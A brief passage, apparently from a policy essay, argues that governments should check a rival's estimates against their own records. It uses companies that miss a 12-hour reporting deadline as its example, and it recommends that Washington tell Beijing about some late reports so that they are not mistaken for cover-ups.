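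A government should also compare the rival's new estimate with its own records. If American companies miss the 12-hour deadline one time in three but Chinese officials think they never do, the signals have led those officials to overestimate Washington's control. Washington should tell Beijing about some of the late reports, because otherwise Chinese officials may mistake the next one for a deliberate cover-up.
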